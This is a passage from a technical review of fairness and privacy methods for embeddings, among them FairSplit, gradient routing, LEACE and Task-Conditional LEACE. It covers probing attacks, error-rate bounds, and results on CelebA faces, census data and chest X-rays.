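The first term penalises dependence in the Fair Space, and the second rewards it in the Sensitive Space. Other terms reduce the variance within classes in the Fair Space and within groups in the Sensitive Space, which makes the dimensions easier to sort. Training alternates between updating the network with the mask fixed and updating the mask with the network fixed.

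Unlike orthogonal training, FairSplit needs the sensitive labels only during training, so anyone can run the encoder on a new photograph without knowing the person's gender.

### The bound on the parity gap

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the shares of two groups that a classifier assigns to a given class. The linear-HSIC bound of Shkabrii and colleagues, described earlier, limits a continuous version of this gap, the distance between the groups' average raw outputs.

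The proof has two steps:

1. The distance between the average outputs is at most a constant times the square root of the linear HSIC between outputs and attribute. The constant is larger when one group is small. For two groups of equal size, the distance is exactly √8 times that square root.
2. Each output is a weighted sum of the Fair Space's dimensions. The root HSIC of the outputs is therefore at most that of the Fair Space multiplied by the Frobenius norm of the weight matrix. With K outputs, *d* dimensions in the Fair Space and no weight larger than B, that norm is at most B√(K d).

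A smaller Fair Space and less dependence both tighten the bound. On trained models, the bound was 2.0 times the actual gap for census income data and 14.3 times the actual gap for criminal records in which the smallest group made up 5% of the people.

The bound does not limit an attacker, who can choose much larger weights or a nonlinear probe.

### What the reserved space contributed

In the main image experiment, a ResNet-18 (a standard image network) predicts whether annotators called the person in a CelebA photograph attractive. Gender is the sensitive attribute. Shkabrii and colleagues added the parts of FairSplit one at a time, averaging five runs of each version:

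| Version | Parity gap (points) | Average precision | Dimensions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 52.8 | 84.5 | 512 |
| HSIC penalty on the whole embedding | 26.6 | 80.7 | 512 |
| Mask added, no losses on the Sensitive Space | 22.2 | 80.1 | 391 |
| Full FairSplit | 18.3 | 80.4 | 334 |

The penalty alone produced 26.2 of the 34.5 points of improvement. Splitting the embedding and training the Sensitive Space produced the other 8.3, with almost no further loss of precision. The order was the same when the task was to predict age group from faces, with race as the sensitive attribute (27.9, 17.8, 15.3 and 12.6 points).

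Another version kept the Sensitive Space and its losses but dropped the penalty on the Fair Space. This is the closest equivalent to GloVe_meta, because it reserves dimensions for the attribute without penalizing its presence in the others. The gap on CelebA was 51.7 points, about the same as with no protection, though one of the five runs failed and gave every photograph the same prediction. On the age task the gap was 33.4 points, worse than with no protection.

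### What the probes found

The ablation measured the parity gap, so it does not show whether the reserved space made gender harder to recover. For that, Shkabrii and colleagues froze the finished models and trained two probes to predict gender, a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers. They also tested FairSplit on CLIP, leaving CLIP itself unchanged and training a small network on top of it for each of four tasks, such as detecting a smile. These are the balanced accuracies, where chance is 50%:

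| Model | Linear probe, whole embedding without FairSplit | Linear probe, Fair Space | Neural-network probe, Fair Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, four tasks | 98–99% | 50–64% | 89–97% |
| ResNet-18, attractiveness | 85.7% | 88.2% | 94.5% |

On CLIP, FairSplit removed most of the linear leakage and left most of the nonlinear leakage.

The ResNet-18 result is worse. A linear probe predicted gender slightly more accurately from the Fair Space than from the whole embedding of a model with no protection. This is probably because the term that rewards dependence in the Sensitive Space trains the network to represent gender more clearly. The linear probe's accuracy on the whole embedding rose from 85.7% to 94.8%, and some of that extra information evidently ended up in the Fair Space.

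Results on other data were mixed. For criminal records with four groups, where chance is 25%, the neural-network probe's accuracy fell from 48.5% without protection to 35.2% on the Fair Space. For faces with three racial groups, it fell from 68.2% to 60.6%. For census records, it fell only from 79.1% to 78.5%, although the parity gap fell from 19.4 to 1.0 points.

### A fairer classifier is not a hidden attribute

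The parity gap depends on one set of weights, trained to predict attractiveness or income, whereas a probe's weights are trained to predict gender as accurately as possible.

Suppose the Fair Space has two dimensions. The first, x, is useful for the task and unrelated to gender. The second, y, is 0.01 for women and −0.01 for men. If a classifier outputs x + y, its average output is only 0.02 higher for women than for men, which would rarely change a decision. But a probe that checks only the sign of y identifies gender correctly every time.

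The fairness gains carry over to other classifiers, as long as they aren't trained to predict gender. With a nonlinear classifier in place of the linear one, the gap on CelebA still fell from 53.7 to 23.1 points. In another test, Shkabrii and colleagues fitted a new linear classifier for age on a Fair Space trained to detect high cheekbones, without using gender labels. On CLIP's features, the gap was 9.1 points, compared with 21.4 for the same procedure without FairSplit.

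FairSplit is therefore a reasonable choice for an organisation that wants its own decisions to depend less on gender, but a poor one for an organisation that plans to publish the vectors. Shkabrii and colleagues acknowledge that it reduces dependence without removing the attribute entirely, and that complete removal would force errors wherever the groups' true rates differ.

### Gradient routing: blocking the updates

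The clearest separation comes from gradient routing, in which chosen examples update only a designated part of a network. Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits, using an encoder to compress each image and a decoder to rebuild it. The encoder turned each image into 32 numbers, with the top 16 meant to encode the digits 0 to 4 and the bottom 16 the digits 5 to 9.

The decoder used all 32 numbers for every image. But when the image was a 3, training blocked the reconstruction gradient through the bottom half, so reconstruction trained only the top half to encode it. For a 7, training blocked the gradient through the top half instead.

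To test the separation, they trained another decoder, which they call a certificate, to reconstruct all ten digits from the bottom half alone. Its training did not affect the encoder. If the bottom half contained usable information about the shape of a 3, the certificate should have been able to reconstruct one.

The training also included two penalties. An L1 penalty adds the absolute values of the 32 numbers to the loss, so any number other than zero has a cost. A correlation penalty discourages the two halves from varying together. The table gives the certificate's average error per pixel under different kinds of training:

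| Training | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and both penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing and L1 penalty only | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Routing, no penalties, a separate decoder for each set | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Both penalties, no routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| No routing or penalties, trained only on 5–9 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| No routing, L1 penalty, trained only on 5–9 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

With routing and both penalties, the certificate produced recognisable digits from 5 to 9 and almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The correlation penalty helped but wasn't necessary.

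The fifth row shows why blocking gradients is not enough. An encoder never trained on the digits 0 to 4 still encoded them well enough for a certificate to rebuild them, presumably because the strokes that make up a 9 also make up a 4. The L1 penalty removes this accidental information. For a 3, the bottom half is not rewarded for a more accurate reconstruction but is still penalized for every nonzero number, so training pushes those numbers towards zero.

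### How far the separation goes

This result is much less relevant to sensitive attributes than it first appears. If the certificate produces the same image for every digit from 0 to 4 and recognisable images for 5 to 9, its output reveals which of the two sets a digit belongs to. The bottom half still reveals that a 3 is below 5, even though it hides what the 3 looks like. Similarly, routing women to one half of an embedding and men to the other would make gender obvious from either half.

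The certificate is a flexible neural network, but average pixel error is a fairly coarse measure. A classifier trained to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 using only the bottom half would be a more sensitive test, because it could use faint differences that do little to improve a drawing.

The separation also depended on the set-up. Cloud and colleagues got similar errors for most other ways of dividing the digits, and could even split the encoding into ten parts, one per digit, but the drawings differed less strikingly. The clean result also needed a heavy L1 penalty and training images without rotations or other alterations. Cloud and colleagues call this kind of separation "unnatural" for handwritten digits. When they applied the method to photographs of 100 kinds of object, the halves separated well but the classifier became significantly less accurate. Brief checks suggested that the routing,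 not the penalty, caused the loss of accuracy.

A follow-up post, *creating interpretable latent spaces with gradient routing*, represents each digit with only ten numbers and lets readers change each number with a slider. The reconstructions are poor, and the post gives the unnatural representation as one possible reason.

Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single dimension of the internal vectors in a 303-million-parameter language model. Related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that dimension, and increasing the dimension's value made the model write about California. The reserved dimension therefore carries the concept, but the other dimensions may also carry it.

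### Later work on routing and anchoring

More recent work on routing has mostly reserved parts of a language model for a dangerous subject, so that developers can delete those parts. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) assigns some parameters to the subject during training and sets them to zero afterwards. Its main advantage is that the labels can be incomplete, because unlabelled texts on the subject still mostly updated the reserved parameters.

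*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar method to a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks (the experts). The method reserves some experts for hazardous text, which updates only those experts. General text updates only the original experts, and the reserved ones are switched off while the model trains on it, so the original experts must learn to work without them. The paper argues that any hazardous knowledge already in the original experts then decays.

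Both methods try to remove a model's information about a subject. Success at this is only weak evidence that a sensitive attribute can be removed, because the attribute is a property of each item and the model must still represent the item after the attribute is gone.

*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) is closer to an embedding with reserved dimensions. It fixes a concept's direction in advance and uses labels on less than 0.1% of the data to pull the concept towards that direction. In small autoencoders for colours, suppressing or deleting a concept had little effect on the rest. The experiments used only low-dimensional embeddings.

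### Comparing the partitions

The strength of the tests differed as much as the methods did:

| Model | What acted on the remaining dimensions | Strongest probe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GN-GloVe | Penalty on neutral words along one direction | Kernel SVM, reserved number possibly included | 96.5% accuracy, compared with 98.7% for ordinary GloVe |
| GN-GloVe, reserved number deleted | The same penalty | Clustering without labels | 88.5–100% match with gender |
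| FairSplit on CLIP | Gaussian HSIC penalty | Neural network | 89–97% balanced accuracy |
| FairSplit on ResNet-18 | Gaussian HSIC penalty | Neural network | 94.5% balanced accuracy |
| Digit autoencoder | Blocked gradients and an L1 penalty | Neural-network decoder | Rebuilt 5–9 but not 0–4 |

The failure seen in graphs therefore also occurs with gender, even with penalties designed to prevent it. PFRNet, the split autoencoder for faces, fits the same pattern.

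The digit autoencoder did better because its bottom half was not needed to reconstruct the digits 0 to 4, so training could push those codes towards zero without making the reconstructions worse. This is not possible for gender or party, because the remaining dimensions have to describe women and men, or liberals and conservatives, in enough detail to be useful, and the probes use those details to predict the attribute.

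## When the attribute overlaps with information that must be kept

No training method can remove all leakage when the information that makes an embedding useful includes the attribute. In face recognition, the simplest case, a template has to identify its owner. Öztürk and colleagues prove that a template that does this perfectly can't be independent of gender if each person has one recorded gender. Anyone who could identify the person from the template would also know their recorded gender, whereas an independent template would leave uncertainty about gender unchanged.

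Removing gender completely therefore has to make people harder to tell apart. TEMPER lost some verification accuracy when it brought gender leakage close to chance.

### How much identity has to go

The proof doesn't show how large this loss is, and in principle it can be very small. Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* that a vector with no information about an attribute A can keep at most H(X | A) bits of information about the original embedding X. H(X | A) is the average number of bits needed to identify X when A is already known.

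Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely people, half of them women. Identifying one of them takes 10 bits, and gender accounts for one of those, so a vector that contains nothing about gender can keep at most 9 bits about identity. It can reach this limit if every woman is paired with a man and both get the same vector. The shared vector and the person's gender together identify the person, so adding a single reserved number for gender would restore everything the pairing removed. A vector that keeps more than 9 bits about identity must contain at least the excess about gender, so one that keeps 9.5 bits contains at least half a bit about gender.

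With this pairing, only about one in 1,000 pairs of different people would be indistinguishable, the same false-match rate that Öztürk and colleagues allowed in their main verification test. The much larger losses in their experiments therefore don't follow from the proof. The pairing is a lookup table for a fixed list of people. A real system has to handle new faces, which it does by giving similar faces similar vectors, and gender is part of what makes faces similar.

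Dependence can also be harmless. A random serial number identifies a person and so determines their gender, but nobody could predict gender from a serial number they had never seen. Embeddings are riskier because similar items have similar vectors, so an attacker can generalise from labelled people to new ones.

### Links that follow party

A network embedding has to preserve which blogs are close to each other, and close blogs tend to belong to the same party. If a user can read a blog's links off the remaining dimensions, those dimensions can't hide its party from an attacker who knows the parties of the linked blogs. Suppose each link independently has a 91% chance of staying within the party. The majority party among just three linked blogs is then the right one 98% of the time. With 13 links, the median in one version of the network, it is right more than 99.9% of the time.

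The remaining dimensions could hide party only if liberal blogs shared their positions with conservative counterparts, as the paired women and men did in the earlier example of four communities. The user would have to accept that counterparts look close even though they rarely link to each other. Some groups, such as liberal law professors, may have no counterpart, and then the embedding must either blur the group or reveal its members' party.

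### The cost in classification errors

If the embedding serves a particular prediction task, the cost of hiding the attribute has a simple lower limit. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that for any yes-or-no classifier and any two groups,

error rate in group 0 + error rate in group 1 ≥ base-rate gap − parity gap

The base-rate gap is the difference between the shares of the two groups that truly have the label. The parity gap is the same difference for the classifier's predicted labels.

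The proof starts with the mistakes within each group. Each mistake changes the number of people who get the label by one, so the share who get it differs from the true share by at most that group's error rate. If the classifier's two shares are closer together than the true ones, the two error rates must add up to at least the amount by which the gap shrank.

Shkabrii and colleagues apply this bound to FairSplit's test on predicting attractiveness. The base-rate gap between women and men is 40.0 points, and FairSplit's parity gap was 18.3. The error rates for women and men must therefore add up to at least 21.7 points, so at least one of them is 10.85% or more. For example, if 60% of one group and 20% of the other had the label, a classifier that gave it to 50% and 31.7% would make at least 10 mistakes per 100 people in the first group and 11.7 in the second.

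If the embedding were completely independent of gender, every classifier trained on it would have a parity gap of zero, and the error rates would sum to at least 40 points. An error here is a disagreement with the annotators' opinions, so some errors may be improvements where the labels are prejudiced.

The bound can't be tightened in general. If the label is identical to the attribute, a classifier that gives everyone the same answer has no parity gap. It gets one group entirely right and the other entirely wrong, so the two groups' error rates sum to exactly 100 points. The bound also doesn't weight these error rates by group size, so overall accuracy can stay high while a small group has most of the errors.

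Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on US census records, predicting whether a person earned at least $50,000 while an adversary tried to detect gender. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, a gap of 19.7 points. The last column applies their bound to each result:

| Weight on the adversary | Parity gap (points) | Sum of error rates (points) | Minimum sum (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
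| None | 18.9 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 11.3 | 28.6 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 29.5 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 36.0 | 16.9 |

Cutting the parity gap from 18.9 to 3.2 points added only 2 points to the errors, while cutting it by a further 0.4 points added another 6.5. The errors were well above the minimum throughout, so the bound explains little of this pattern. The bound matters more for accurate classifiers, which make fewer errors to begin with.

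In a more controlled test, Shkabrii and colleagues resampled photographs for a smile detector to change only the base-rate gap. The loss in average precision from using FairSplit rose from 0.9 points at a gap of 5 to 6.7 points at a gap of 45.

### What a permitted label already reveals

The same inequality also sets a minimum for leakage. A classifier that predicts attractiveness perfectly has a parity gap of 40 points, and its output can also be used to guess gender. Guessing "woman" whenever the output is "attractive" gives a balanced accuracy of 50% plus half the parity gap, or 70%. Any embedding that lets others predict attractiveness perfectly therefore also lets them predict gender with at least 70% balanced accuracy.

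He and colleagues built their November 2026 study, *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, around the difference between this kind of inference and the rest. They call it imputation, which means inferring the attribute from a permitted label without looking at the embedding. Let β be the share of items with the label among those that have the attribute, minus the share among those that don't. The highest AUROC that imputation can reach is

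1/2 + |β|/2

The absolute value of β is Zhao and Gordon's base-rate gap. Conditional leakage is the information about the attribute that the embedding adds to what the label already gives, and it makes the attribute predictable among items with the same label.

Without conditional leakage, the embedding is no more informative about the attribute than a noisy copy of the label, so no attacker can exceed the ceiling. A score above the ceiling therefore proves conditional leakage, but a lower score is inconclusive because an attacker may be using additional information while using the label's information badly.

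The term comes from Jayaraman and Evans (2022). *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* compared published attacks on trained models with a baseline that fills in the missing attribute from ordinary correlations in the data. The baseline beat three of the attacks in most of the settings tested and roughly matched a fourth, so the success of those attacks was weak evidence that the models had leaked anything.

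Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* that a useful embedding must reveal something beyond the permitted label if no input fully determines that label. Suppose an embedding raises the accuracy of predicting the label from 50% to 80%, a factor of 1.6. Then there is some property of the input that an attacker with both the embedding and the true label can guess at least 1.6 times as accurately as an attacker with only the label.

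That property could be anything, even something highly artificial, so the theorem doesn't rule out hiding one chosen attribute such as party. The theorem also doesn't hold when the input determines the label with certainty, because one could then release only the label.

Stadler and colleagues found the same trade-off in face images with 12 attributes. Whichever attribute they used as the task, the embedding improved prediction of some other attribute, beyond what the task label implied, by a larger factor than it improved prediction of the task. When they trained the model to hide the worst-leaking attribute, another attribute leaked instead.

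They also warn that imputation can do harm. People who agree to a service that rates attractiveness may not expect it to reveal their gender. Calling an inference "permitted" is a judgment about what the person accepted, which can't be derived mathematically.

### Why two kinds of equal averages conflict

The main example in He et al. is a hospital that wants to share embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can train detectors for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The sensitive attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals invasive treatment. The data are 19,237 X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. Of the images with a tube, 88% show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without one. This gives a β of 0.77 and an imputation ceiling of 0.886.

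LEACE gives images with and without a tube the same average vector. One could instead require the two averages to be equal among patients with the same diagnosis. He et al. prove that an embedding can't satisfy both requirements if the label and the attribute are associated and a linear score can still detect the label.

Here is an invented score for pneumothorax that shows the conflict:

| Images | Average without pneumothorax | Average with pneumothorax | Overall average |
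|---|---|---|---|
| No tube | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Tube, equal averages within each diagnosis | 0 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Tube, equal averages overall | −0.77 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

In the second row, the tube makes no difference once the diagnosis is known, but the overall averages differ by 0.77 because more of the images with tubes show a pneumothorax. In general, the difference is β times the gap between the two diagnoses, so it is zero only if β is zero or the score is useless for diagnosis.

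In the third row, lowering every score for images with a tube by 0.77 removes the overall difference. However, the score now reveals the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. It also detects pneumothorax less well, because treated patients with a pneumothorax score 0.23, barely above healthy patients without a tube.

He and colleagues derive a formula for this damage, assuming that scores are normally distributed with equal spread. If the detector ranks the diagnoses within each tube group with an AUROC of Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then the AUROC for treated patients against healthy patients without a tube becomes Φ((1 − β)x). An AUROC of 0.90 would fall to about 0.62. On the real X-rays, LEACE reduced the AUROC for these pairs from 0.949 to 0.614.

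A stronger method doesn't prevent conditional leakage. Even an embedding that is fully independent of the attribute must leak information about it conditional on an associated label if the embedding contains any information about that label.

### An independent vector that reveals the attribute

Conditional leakage can occur even when the label and the attribute are unrelated. He et al. give an example based on exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. Let the label and the attribute be independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let the embedding be their XOR.

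The embedding is 1 half the time whatever the attribute is, so it is independent of the attribute, and no probe could beat chance. But an attacker who knows that the label is 1 can infer the attribute, which is 1 when the embedding is 0 and 0 when the embedding is 1.

This embedding is also independent of the label, so the attacker has to get the label elsewhere. That is often easy, because data released for training commonly comes with labels.

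### Erasing within each label

He and colleagues propose a variant called Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which equalises the averages within each label and allows the overall averages to differ. It needs both the label and the attribute for the images used to fit it. For the X-rays, the fitting works like this:

1. Create a column of numbers for the images without pneumothorax. Each entry is 1 or 0 for tube or no tube, minus the share of these images that have a tube (1.1%). Every image with pneumothorax gets a zero.
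2. Create a second column for the images with pneumothorax in the same way, subtracting their share of tubes (39.2%).
3. Use LEACE to make the embedding uncorrelated with both columns at once.

The first two steps take out what the diagnosis implies about the tube, so the eraser targets only what is left. It removes at most two directions from the embedding, while LEACE removes one. The hospital can apply the resulting fixed formula to new images without knowing the diagnosis or the tube status.

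On the images used for fitting, the remaining linear association with the tube is exactly what the diagnosis alone would produce. This guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear leakage.

### Results on the X-rays

He and colleagues kept all of a patient's images on one side of each split, and fitted the erasers and the attackers on different patients. The attackers were logistic regression and a neural network, and the main score uses whichever did better on validation data. The within-diagnosis scores come from attackers who also know the diagnosis. These are the AUROCs with RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays:

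| Test | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within the same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear detector | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural-network detector | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

On the original embeddings, the ordinary attack scores above the 0.886 ceiling, which is enough to prove that they leak more than the diagnosis implies. After LEACE, the score for pairs that share a diagnosis is 0.771, far above chance, so some of this excess leakage remains. An auditor using only the ordinary attack would miss it, because that attack scores 0.804, which is below the ceiling. The ordinary score is insensitive to this leak because only about a fifth of the pairs it compares share a diagnosis.

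TC-LEACE cut the linear detector's loss from 0.176 to 0.042, with almost the same conditional leakage as LEACE. Some of this improvement could have come from preserving information about the tube, which the detector can use as a shortcut to the diagnosis. But the detector also did better than under LEACE on images without a tube (0.854 compared with 0.808). An ordinary audit would still rate TC-LEACE as leakier, because it scores higher when the audit uses the embedding alone.

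TC-LEACE's smaller loss in detection performance matters mainly to people who train linear detectors. A neural-network detector lost only 0.021 with LEACE and 0.015 with TC-LEACE. Neither method did much to stop a neural-network attacker, so TC-LEACE gives roughly the same limited protection with less harm to detection.

Part of the remaining linear leak came from estimation error. When He and colleagues fitted TC-LEACE on the same embeddings that the hospital would release, the linear attacker scored 0.502 and 0.483 within the two diagnoses, compared with 0.564 and 0.530 for LEACE fitted in the same way.

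### When regression makes the leak worse

He and colleagues also tested a method that regresses the attribute out of the embeddings, using every image's true tube status. It raised the neural-network attacker's score within the same diagnosis for all three image models they tried:

| Image model | Original | After regression | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.877 | 0.944 | 0.067 |
| DINOv2 | 0.814 | 0.880 | 0.066 |
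| BiomedCLIP | 0.803 | 0.946 | 0.142 |

The invented pneumothorax score shows how this can happen. If a score does not differ by tube status within a diagnosis, regression still subtracts the overall difference of 0.77 from the score of every image with a tube. This turns the second row of that table into the third, where the score does differ by tube status within a diagnosis.

Orthogonal training also subtracts a different amount from each group according to its true label. Dropping the reserved dimensions might therefore leave vectors that reveal party to someone who knows a related property, such as a blog's religion. Palowitch and Perozzi did not test for this. The X-ray result may not carry over to their model, because it keeps adjusting the vectors after each projection.

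### Results on 85 pairs of facial attributes

He and colleagues tested how much depends on the strength of the association, using 85 pairs of attributes from the CelebA photographs, such as smiling as the label and high cheekbones as the attribute. In this test, described earlier, linear probes stayed close to chance after LEACE, but a neural network reached an AUROC of 0.863 to 0.903 on new people. Among photographs with the same label, the better of the two attackers scored 0.860 to 0.900, depending on the image model. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the original conditional leakage, measured as this score minus 0.5.

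Ordinary and conditional scores differed by only about 0.003 on average here, because most of the pairs are weakly associated. TC-LEACE's benefit over LEACE was also small across all 85 pairs, and it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The benefit was substantial in the most strongly associated third of pairs, where TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the linear detector's loss on comparisons between people with and without the attribute. In the most weakly associated third, that loss was slightly higher with TC-LEACE than with LEACE.

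The case for TC-LEACE therefore rests largely on the X-ray results, which cover one pair of attributes at one hospital. Each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax, and He and colleagues explored these data before fixing their hypotheses. The study covers only binary labels and attributes, and it tests only linear erasers.

### What an auditor should report

A single score for the whole population is not enough when an embedding has a permitted use. He and colleagues recommend reporting the imputation ceiling and the scores of nonlinear attackers within each label. Each label's scores should be reported separately, because an average can hide a group in which the attack works well.

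The choice of attacker also affects how much leakage is measured. After LEACE, the main score within the same diagnosis was 0.671 for DINOv2 and 0.648 for BiomedCLIP, but the neural network alone reached 0.723 and 0.731. The validation data had too few images with a tube but no pneumothorax to choose attackers by their conditional scores, so the selection sometimes picked the weaker attacker. Reporting every attacker would be safer.

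The chance level must also account for the association between tube and diagnosis, so He et al. shuffled the tube labels within each diagnosis. This preserves that association but removes any other link between the labels and the embeddings. On the X-rays, scores of up to about 0.58 could arise by chance under this shuffling, so the conditional score of 0.771 is well above chance.

An auditor should still report the ordinary score from the embedding alone. This score is the relevant one for an attacker without labels, and it includes the imputation that Stadler and colleagues consider potentially harmful. On the X-rays, the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886, so even a perfect conditional eraser would leave a patient's treatment fairly easy to guess.

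Owners release many network embeddings for any use, so these embeddings have no single permitted label to condition on. All the information about party in the remaining dimensions then counts as leakage. To use the conditional test, the owner would first have to decide what the embedding is for.
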